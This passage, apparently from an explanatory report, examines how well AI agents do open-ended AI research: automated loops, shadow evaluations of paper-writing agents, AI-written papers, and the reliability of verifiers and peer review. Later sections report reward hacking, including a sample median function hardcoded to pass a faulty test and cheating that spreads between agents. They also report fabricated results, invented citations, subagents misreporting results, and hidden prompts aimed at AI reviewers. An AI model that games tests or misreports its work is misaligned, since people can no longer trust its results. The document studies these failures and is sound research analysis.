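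Wen and colleagues applied an idea that had scored 0.78 on the small models to Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. They tested only one idea and suspect that a better way of drawing out the large model's preferences might have helped. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and data the agents worked with.

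An August follow-up by Anthropic had more success. Agents retrained models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours. Anthropic's usual training had closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8.

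So results from such a loop can reach a production model. But Sonnet 5 could experiment on the large model directly, which avoids the problem of transferring ideas from a small one and makes each trial more expensive. The agents mostly refined published methods, and 98% of their proposals for reducing flattery used the same method. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

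### What a fixed score leaves out

The same loop can rewrite an agent's own code or post-train a small model, as in the benchmark PostTrainBench, if someone supplies a score. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents can't decide which hypotheses deserve attention or what evidence would settle a question by trying to improve a score.

The score also has to be cheap to obtain, which usually means testing on small models. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains came from ideas whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer. On a small model, an idea like that may score no better than what it replaces, in which case the loop will discard it. Testing on full-sized models would avoid this mistake, but METR notes that a single trial of a change to pre-training might cost millions of dollars.

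A score can also leave out much of what makes an improvement useful. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less helpful for other models than human contributions. Those contributions often change the design of the model or the system around it. Wen and colleagues add that a production team cares whether a method suits its hardware and existing software. A designer could include these factors in the score, but would first have to decide, for example, how many lines of extra code a 1% speedup is worth.

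Anthropic argues that running many cheap experiments may make up for poor research taste, which would shift the bottleneck from having ideas to designing good evaluations. The weak-to-strong result supports this for experiments that take a couple of hours on small models. Designing an evaluation is itself difficult research, and people seldom get it right the first time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes AlphaEvolve runs that made "meaningless progress", in which a program raised its score by returning a type of data that the evaluation function wasn't designed to handle. A user who notices this has to rewrite the function and restart the search.

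## Choosing questions and designing studies

Before any agent started on the NanoGPT speedrun, the organisers had decided that a faster way of training a small model was worth finding and had defined what would count as success. In open-ended research, the researcher makes these decisions before the first experiment and keeps revising them between experiments.

### Decisions that come without a score

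Take the invented project on arithmetic mistakes again, in which a team trains a model on worked examples that include a check after each calculation. Its ten tasks depend on four decisions:

| Decision | In the arithmetic project | When the team might learn whether it chose well |
|---|---|---|
| Which question to work on | Arithmetic mistakes, or something else, such as made-up citations | Months later, if users find the next model better |
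| Which hypotheses to test | The model doesn't check its work, or it never learned long multiplication properly | After several experiments, and only for the hypotheses it tested |
| What evidence would settle the question | Fewer mistakes than a copy trained without the checks | When somebody finds a flaw in the comparison or fails to repeat the result |
| When to drop the approach | After two failed training runs, or after ten | Possibly never, because the team stops collecting evidence |

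Researchers wait longer to learn whether they chose a good question or study design than to get an error figure from a training run, which takes minutes or hours. The eventual result is also hard to interpret. If the project fails, the question may have been poor or the code may have a bug. If it succeeds and cuts mistakes by 2%, the team still doesn't know whether work on citations would have helped users more, because it never tried that.

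Experts could provide a quick score by rating proposals before anyone carries them out. Two studies led by Chenglei Si at Stanford University tested how useful such ratings are.

### Research ideas before and after the work

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language-model researchers to write one idea each. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting a model, on topics such as bias, coding and mathematics. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. It wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, which left only about 5%, and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Si and colleagues had tested the ranking method on pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

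A model rewrote every proposal in the same style so that the writing wouldn't reveal whether a person or an AI had come up with the idea. Seventy-nine experts then rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, though perhaps slightly less feasible.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed some of these ideas further. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea, 24 from the agent and 19 from people. The researchers could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

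| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and they lost their early lead. The AI ideas' final scores were lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the human ideas were better.

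Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once a project was finished, reviewers could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that almost nobody had raised at the proposal stage. Some AI proposals called for studies with native speakers or other experts, which sounded impressive but cost too much. In six projects, the researchers replaced these studies with automatic grading. Excluding those six projects did not change the result.

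Part of the drop may come from how the agent chose its ideas. Each person submitted one idea, while the agent submitted the few that looked best from roughly 200 per topic. Choosing ideas by how good they look tends to favor ones that look better than they are, whether a person or an agent thought of them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now too old for these scores to be much evidence about current models' ideas. The ratings before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. This second finding should stay relevant for longer, and it means that expert opinion of a proposal is a poor substitute for a result, at least for ideas like these.

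### The shadow evaluations

If ideas are hard to judge on paper, an alternative is to let an agent carry out a whole project and ask people who have already worked on the same question to judge it. Kirgis and colleagues did this in August 2026, and call the method a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer because the paper is unpublished, and the graders have spent months on the question, whereas an ordinary reviewer may have a few hours.

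They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Personas question was whether researchers can describe a chatbot's personality as a position along several traits, such as cheerfulness or caution, and control it by directly changing the model's parameters. The TabPFN question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that, without access to the correct answers for the new data, would go off when accuracy had fallen but not when the change in the data was harmless.

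Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, web access, and five days to work. It could also get reviews of its drafts from three outside reviewing tools and from a second AI agent, which saw only the finished document. The team didn't suggest an approach to either question. It stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline to six days, and ask for a rewrite when the first drafts were unreadable.

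The authors rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

They objected that the Personas agent had picked five traits by hand without a principled reason. It had also trained the model on text typical of each trait and then measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait, which could make the control look better than it was. The TabPFN agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

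### How the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five kinds of failure. The agents had a poor sense of what a good paper requires. Both tested their ideas on small datasets they wrote themselves or generated artificially, and then presented weak negative results as important findings. They also settled on an approach much too early. The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods. It ran a quick test of one, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two.

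Small tests are especially harmful when an agent treats a failed test as conclusive. If a test is so small that it detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failure will discard 70% of its good ideas. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so they discarded those first and ended up with the least interesting ones.

The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. The AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it identified many of the problems that the human graders raised later. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats until the paper was honest but contributed little, whereas a researcher might have redesigned the experiment. They tended to treat fatal and minor objections as equally important, and gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had rated some early drafts favorably.

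Neither agent started over. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours. It then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist, and spent the remaining days supporting that claim. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had nothing worth publishing. Even so, a person with several days left would probably have tried something else.

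The other two failures have less to do with research taste. The agents managed their resources badly and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected its paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how long work takes, and don't recognise that they can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. The agents also lost track of their instructions as the days passed. They ignored rules about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

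A better harness might fix some of this. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese repost of a *Nature* news report, reports that some experts thought the system had too few guardrails. Zhong and colleagues wrote skills to counter a similar habit, and these helped, though on tasks with a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues had less success when they asked Claude Fable 5 to rewrite the harness after some pilot runs. It made broad changes based on a single example, which is close to the mistake the new harness was supposed to prevent, and the changes didn't seem to address the basic problems.

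### What the agents did well

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. This surprised the people running the study, because before seeing any results, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

Neither agent tried to make its results look better than they were. Both dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

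The researchers who wrote the two papers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect, a minor result that interested the Personas graders.

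These agents started with something like Whewell's "happy thought" but failed at designing a fair test, reading the result and deciding what to do next, which make up much of what he considered teachable.

### How far to trust two rejections

The team repeated the TabPFN project with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Whenever the agent stopped early, the harness sent it back to work with a fresh review. Most of the failures reappeared, though this agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. It did find a real dataset with shifted data, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but the evidence still covers only two research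 questions.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the problem. No human researcher was given the same six days. The original authors had taken months and used far more computing, so a person might also have produced a poor paper in that time, although probably not with half the budget left over.

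In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge another possible source of bias. Both helped lead the study, and both are known for their position on recursive self-improvement. The paper says that members of its core team think runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the reviews.

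These biases would have to be large to change the verdict, because a borderline acceptance is a 4 on the conference's scale and the papers fell two and three points short. Readers can also check the graders' objections against the reviews. The finding that these agents failed at these questions is solid, but how well it applies to other questions and newer models is much less certain.

### Newer models on open scientific questions

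Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to include it in a larger set of shadow evaluations. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a related task.

Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, supplied 15 directions for research that would follow up their own papers, along with the conditions a follow-up would have to meet. The topics included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials, and all the work could be done in code. About half of the directions had no single number to improve. For example, one was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum method could tolerate, so the agent had to decide which experiments would answer the question. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and restarted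 agents that stopped too soon.

None of the 135 papers from nine agents met every condition. That result sounds worse than it is, because a single missing log was enough to fail a paper, and 128 of them lacked some required file or record. The partial scores are more informative:

| Model | Share of the scientists' conditions met | Papers that met at least 90% of the conditions for scientific success |
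|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.0% | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.0% | 2 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models from the shadow evaluations, did worse than their successors. Some caution is necessary because GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. Nobody has pursued these directions before, so there is also no human score for comparison.

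Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs by hand and found that poor backtracking was still common. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had not met a requirement and either wrote up the shortfall or carried on with a weaker solution. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's new method performed worse than the existing one on the full dataset, missed its target for learning from little data, and did worse on all three new materials. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these results and based the paper on them. In 21 runs, the agent replaced the required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal.

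More time did not seem to help, as each agent's longer runs scored no better than its shorter ones. This fits the shadow evaluations, where agents stopped with time and money left. However, agents may take longer on harder problems, which could hide a benefit from extra time.

### Poor ideas or poor execution?

A project can fail because the idea was bad or because a good idea was carried out badly. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, found a way to separate the two. They took five well-regarded AI papers from 2025, removed the method each had proposed, and asked an agent running GPT-5 to invent something that beat the earlier methods. It succeeded in 1 of 15 runs. Then they told the agent the main idea of the missing method and let it try again.

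The hint did not help much, so GPT-5 was apparently limited more by execution than by choosing the idea. On two tasks, the agent implemented the idea successfully but still scored below the older methods. On another, which required generating artificial training data, the agent described the approach correctly, but its program never produced any data.

That has probably changed. By August 2026, agents could do all the engineering of a six-day project, so repeating the hint experiment with a current model would be very useful. If agents now succeeded with the hint where they failed without it, that would be strong evidence that choosing hypotheses had become the main obstacle.

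Garikaparthi and colleagues also found that the agents' ideas were very similar. In more than 20 runs on one task, every method was a renamed variation on the same approach, often influenced by the older methods in the agent's starting code. Si's first study had already found near-duplicate ideas, and Anthropic's agents still showed the same pattern in August 2026 when they worked on flattery. Because each idea can look fine even when the collection is far too narrow, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the whole range of ideas that models produce with the range in published papers.

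A model might make up for weak judgement by making many attempts, but this is less likely to work if its ideas are similar. If each idea has a one in fifty chance of success and the ideas are independent, a hundred attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success. That chance may fall to little more than one in fifty if all hundred are versions of the same idea.

### Anthropic's test of the next step

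Researchers also make much smaller choices all day, such as which log to read or which setting to test next. To find choices that had gone badly, Anthropic searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 points where the researcher's choice had sent the session off course for a while.

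Various Claude models were then given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude with access to the session's outcome judged whether each proposal was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those from Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best in April 2026, 64% of the time.

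This test can't show whether Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers overall, because the company picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Anthropic itself says the comparison is not like for like. Suppose a researcher chooses well in 80% of all moments and a model in 64%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In the moments where the researcher chose badly, the model would still choose well 64% of the time, so it would win most of those comparisons despite being worse overall. The selection could also work against the model, since the chosen moments were probably harder than average, which would lower its score.

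The rise from 51% to 64% is more meaningful, because the models were tested on the same 129 moments. Each figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Claude judged the suggestions and may favour those that resemble its own. The test also covers only choices whose consequences appeared before a session ended. It is reasonable evidence that models are getting better at short-range decisions, but weak evidence about longer-range ones, such as whether to begin the investigation at all.

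### Can models learn research taste?

Anthropic leaves open whether more of the current kind of training will give models research taste. The results so far suggest that it can, at least for decisions within a project. Newer models choose better next steps and meet more of scientists' conditions. The stronger models in the August speedrun also had better experimental habits. None of the studies shows evidence of a permanent limit. Two companies' models could share failures just because both companies train mostly on tasks with quick, clear scores.

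The harder problem is finding something to train on. People acquire research taste from perhaps a few dozen projects over a career, but current training methods usually need far more attempts, each with a score. Si's second study took about 4,400 hours of skilled work to produce 43 outcomes. Using agents would be cheaper, and a frontier company could afford the $30 million in model credits needed for ten thousand projects, each with the budget of a shadow evaluation. But the company would also need thousands of good questions and someone to grade ten thousand papers, when grading just two took experts considerable care.

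AI reviewers could do the grading if they were reliable, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research quality could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers correctly rejected every final draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Research summarised in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* found that AI reviews focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. A model trained to score well with such a reviewer might learn to write careful papers that contribute little. The shadow evaluations produced two such papers even without that training.

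Si and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether an idea will work before anyone tries it. The model could learn from papers with known results, then rank new ideas or provide the score in reinforcement learning. The ranking method in the first study was a crude version of this, but it predicted which papers reviewers would accept rather than which ideas work. Published papers are also a biased source because they leave out most failures, whereas AI companies have records of thousands of their agents' failed experiments. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists such predictors as an open problem, along with systems that use experimental results to improve the next round of ideas.

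A predictor of this kind would work best on ideas that resemble earlier ones. It would probably be least reliable on an unusual idea like the Transformer, where good judgement matters most. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that agents will speed up work whose results can be checked, such as making models more efficient, but doubt that this alone will lead to broad self-improvement. They plan to run shadow evaluations regularly to measure how quickly targeted training could overcome the other weaknesses.

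Even regular shadow evaluations would not test the most important decision, which is what to investigate. In the two NeurIPS papers, researchers supplied the questions. National laboratory scientists supplied the directions in their own work with models, and Anthropic's researchers had already chosen what to investigate. Si's first study came closest to testing a model's choice of problem, but it limited the ideas to prompting and seven set topics. OpenAI's records wouldn't provide the missing evidence either, because planning makes up so little of what its agents write. A company could test this directly by having a model rank the projects its teams propose, sealing the ranking, and comparing it with the results a year or two later. It would also need to fund a few rejected projects at random, because otherwise it would have no results for those it turned down.

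## Checking results and producing complete papers

In a workflow that repeats without supervision, a verifier checks whether the agent's answers are right, and every later step builds on the answers it accepts. The workflow can therefore run unattended only as far as people can trust the verifier.

That trust depends partly on how many of the changes being tested actually help. The invented skill for comparing training runs passes a worthless change about 4% of the time. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 changes, 50 of them help, and the skill passes all 50. It also passes about 38 of the 950 worthless ones, so 43% of the changes the team adopts do nothing. Once the agent has used up the easy improvements, perhaps only 10 changes in 1,000 help. With the same accuracy, the skill then passes those 10 and about 40 worthless ones, so 80% of the adopted changes do nothing.

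### What each kind of verifier misses

This is a rough ranking, with the most reliable verifier first:

| Verifier | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the ones before | Whether the formal statement is the theorem people wanted |
| Score on held-out data | The method works on new examples of the same kind | Anything the score leaves out |
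| Replication | The same steps give the same result again | Mistakes in the steps themselves |
| Human reviewer | An expert finds the paper convincing | Faults that show only in the code |
| Model reviewer | A model finds the paper convincing | The same faults, and attempts to manipulate it |

The verifiers near the top are reliable largely because they check narrow claims. *No. 036* of The Hallway Track, a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026), describes an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication in which the theorem in the text doesn't match the version the computer checked. The same issue covers mathematicians who are trying to extract a readable proof from a formally verified one that nobody yet understands. People can't learn much from that result until they understand it.

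Held-out scores become less informative when agents can try repeatedly, as Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents did. Replication, meanwhile, can miss coding errors. An earlier issue, Torres (2026, *No. 034*), reports an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. The results of 85% were computationally reproducible, yet 26 articles contained substantive coding errors. Since only 16 or 17 articles had results that could not be reproduced, at least nine of the articles with errors had reproducible results.

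AI reviews of papers vary a great deal with the model and the prompt. In a November 2026 benchmark with 357 planted errors, the choice of model alone changed the detection rate by 50 percentage points. In another experiment that Torres describes, one change to the prompt more than quadrupled the rate at which models accepted the same published papers. Some researchers have also hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their figures.

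The company Sakana AI built a model reviewer for its AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reviewer's verdicts on papers from 2025 with a conference's real decisions. The reviewer's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% when one committee's decisions were compared with another's. However, the model accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected, while people accepted 17%.

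For automated research, accepting bad papers is usually a worse mistake than rejecting good ones. If 10 papers in 100 deserve acceptance, then at those error rates the model would accept about 8 good papers and 47 bad ones, while people would accept about 5 good ones and 15 bad ones. Neither is a good filter, but human reviewers rank higher in the table because they accept far fewer bad papers. A model that runs the code may well be more reliable than a person who only reads the manuscript.

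### From idea to manuscript

The AI Scientist first builds a list of ideas in a field that the user names, then searches the literature and drops ideas that closely resemble published work. One version of the system starts from a working program that people supply and runs up to five planned experiments in order. The other writes its own code and tries several variants of an experiment at once. It marks a variant as buggy if it crashes or produces unclear plots, then either repairs it or builds on one that works. After each stage, a model picks the most promising variant to carry into the next. The stages are a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations, which remove parts of a method to find out which ones matter. The system then fills in a conference template section by section, looks up citations and sends the paper to the model reviewer.

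*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 version produced papers for about $15 each. For a stricter test, Sakana submitted three papers from the version that writes its own code to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference. Staff picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit the papers. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were reviewing came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three averaged 6.33 out of 10, above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three ordinary papers. Lu and colleagues judged that none of Sakana's three was good enough for the main conference.

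Intology's Zochi passed a more selective review. In 2025 the main conference of ACL, the leading venue for research on language processing, accepted a Zochi paper on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. ACL had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before. People chose the field, made the figures, checked the results and code, and answered the reviewers, although Intology's announcement, *zochi publishes a paper*, calls the work independent. They also decided that this paper was worth submitting, and the announcement doesn't give the number of other papers Zochi had written. A workshop had already reviewed an earlier version.

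The company Analemma ran one such system, FARS, in public in early 2026, and nobody selected the best papers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (*FARS*, 2026) gave it nine starting topics and left it alone for 417 hours. It wrote 166 papers, more than half of them on topics outside those nine.

FARS is a fixed workflow with four stages. In the first stage, one agent drafts a proposal, a second criticizes it, and a third decides whether to accept it. A planning agent then breaks the study into small steps, because agents given a free-form goal tend to rush and declare the task finished too early. The experiment agent sets up its software, runs the existing methods for comparison, and tests the new one. If the new method fails, FARS skips the detailed analysis and writes up the negative result. In the last stage, one agent decides which claims the evidence supports, and then another writes the text.

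Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers to review the papers on ICLR's scale, where 6 out of 10 is the mark for acceptance:

| System | Papers judged | Result | Human help | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 3, at a workshop | 1 above the bar | Staff selected outputs at each stage | About $140 for the successful one |
| Zochi | 1, at a main conference | Accepted | Staff chose the field, made figures, checked everything and answered reviewers | Not published |
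| FARS | 140 of 166, by volunteers | 16 averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one review | Nine starting topics | About $1,120 |

The $140 figure comes from Gadget Review's *AI-Authored Paper Passes Peer Review, Academia Completely Loses Its Mind*, so it is less certain than the FARS one.

The average FARS paper scored 3.23. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two averaged 6, the acceptance mark. If that rate held for all 166 papers, each paper at that mark would have cost about $53,000, not including the cost of paying people to find it among the others. The volunteer reviewers were also lenient in one respect, because they did not mark papers down for being short.

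A model reviewer gave the same papers an average score of 5.00 but scored only 1.8% of them 6 or above. Its scores evidently bunched in the middle, which makes it a poor tool for picking out the best papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which also had reviewers inspect the code and data behind each paper, comes to a similar conclusion about this reviewer.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 research problems. The model reviewer that gave FARS 5.00 gave ScientistTwo's papers 5.7, more than it gives the average paper accepted at leading conferences. These results are good evidence of progress since FARS, particularly on problems with a clear score to beat, but weaker evidence that human experts would accept the papers, because models wrote the reviews.

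### One paper, two committees

Even acceptance by human experts is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it seems. NeurIPS has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, without telling either committee. In 2014, the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed about 23% of 882 papers when the experiment was repeated in 2021. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

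Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 scores to find out why. They split each score into three parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the score that reviewer *j* gave paper *i*. In this score, *f*ᵢ is the part that all reviewers share, *b*ⱼ is how generous reviewer *j* is in general, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is reviewer *j*'s personal opinion of paper *i*. The variance of *f* was 1.28 and that of *ε* was 1.27, so after correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion.

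A developer can take advantage of this noise by submitting many papers. In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. Ten such papers would have about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance. Really bad papers would do worse, because many rejected papers are near misses. But papers cost little to generate, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can announce the acceptances without mentioning the rejections. Sakana reported all three of its results, so its single success is easier to interpret than most.

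Cortes and Lawrence also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Review scores had no relation to citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere tended to have more citations if their scores were higher. They concluded that reviewers are good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. If so, the low scores for FARS are better evidence about quality than the acceptance of Zochi's paper.

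A single model that replaced such erratic committees could be consistent and still choose papers badly. Cortes and Lawrence warn against valuing consistency for its own sake, because two committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly. An unusual paper that one human committee rejects may succeed with the next, but if every conference used the same model, its blind spots would shut out the same kinds of paper everywhere.

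### Errors in the papers

FARS's reviewers could inspect each paper's code, logs and raw results, which ordinary reviewers seldom do. They recorded integrity violations in 39 of the 140 papers. The problems they described most often were:

| Problem | Reviews that describe it, out of 282 | Reviews that also record a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiments, such as unfair comparisons or unfavourable runs left out | 64 | 22 |
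| Numbers that contradict each other | 37 | 19 |
| Faulty language or reasoning | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist as described | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 | 13 |

A program can catch some of these errors fairly easily. Google's audit of ScientistTwo found no invented references among 1,814, reran the code, and compared each written method with the code. Yet *Skills, Benchmarks, and Verification Are What AI-Assisted Research Needs* notes that papers with fabricated citations passed human review at NeurIPS 2025. The reviewers presumably assumed, as most readers do, that the citations were real.

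Leaving out bad runs is harder to detect because a reader has to know the runs took place. FARS keeps its logs and treats negative results as publishable, which should reduce the incentive to omit them, but reviewers still found omissions.

Reading a system's logs cannot reveal weak judgement of novelty. The AI Scientist compares its ideas with existing papers, but an idea can be unlike anything in the literature because nobody thought it worth trying. FARS's reviewers rated its papers lower for contribution than for soundness or presentation, and none gave the top mark for contribution. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, raters found the agents' studies more rigorous but less novel and less significant, according to Torres.

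### A score that rises while the goal does not

Some false results come from reward hacking, the behaviour that Lenat saw when an EURISKO heuristic credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries. A small invented example shows how it works. An agent has to write a function that finds the median, the middle value of a list, and its score is the share of 20 tests that the function passes. One test is faulty. It expects the median of 3, 1, 2 to be 3, when the right answer is 2. Correct code therefore scores 19 out of 20. The agent can get full marks by adding two lines:

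```
def median(values):
    if values == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 3
    ordered = sorted(values)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

A correct function might score only 95% because one of its tests is faulty. A model can cheat by changing the function to pass that test, which raises the score to 100% but makes the function give a wrong answer that it didn't give before. In a research project, the faulty test might be an evaluation with some wrong answers in its key. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version would adopt the cheat and discard the correct version.

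### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used faulty tests like this one to study agents that share their work. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could submit correct code or report the bad test. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

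Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the team's record cheated anyway, even though it was nearly always labelled "rejected". They could still see how to do it from the code. Shared records of failed attempts helped agents in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, but they also risk spreading cheats. A team could reduce the risk by recording that an attempt was a cheat and deleting its code, though Vaid did not test that.

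Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are therefore strong evidence that cheating can spread, but they provide little evidence about how often it starts in a working laboratory. Companies that let research agents read each other's code, as Anthropic did in its weak-to-strong experiment, should still be worried.

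### Hidden tests, private scores and second agents

The simplest defence is to score the work on tests the agent can't see. If the hidden tests for the median function use fresh lists, the two extra lines don't raise the score, and they lower it if the tests include the list 3, 1, 2 with the right answer. Hidden data also exposes problems other than cheating. Anthropic's best weak-to-strong method, for example, did much worse on a new coding task than on the data its agents practised on. But hiding the answers did not stop those agents from trying to cheat, so someone still had to inspect their submissions. Reward hacking fell in AIDE², which rewrites its own research agent and tests each change on separate benchmarks.

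Keeping the scoring rule private may also help. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. When agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, removing the sentence had much less effect, reducing the number that copied the cheat from 81 to 68 out of 84. So private scoring seems better at preventing the first cheat than at stopping other agents from copying it.

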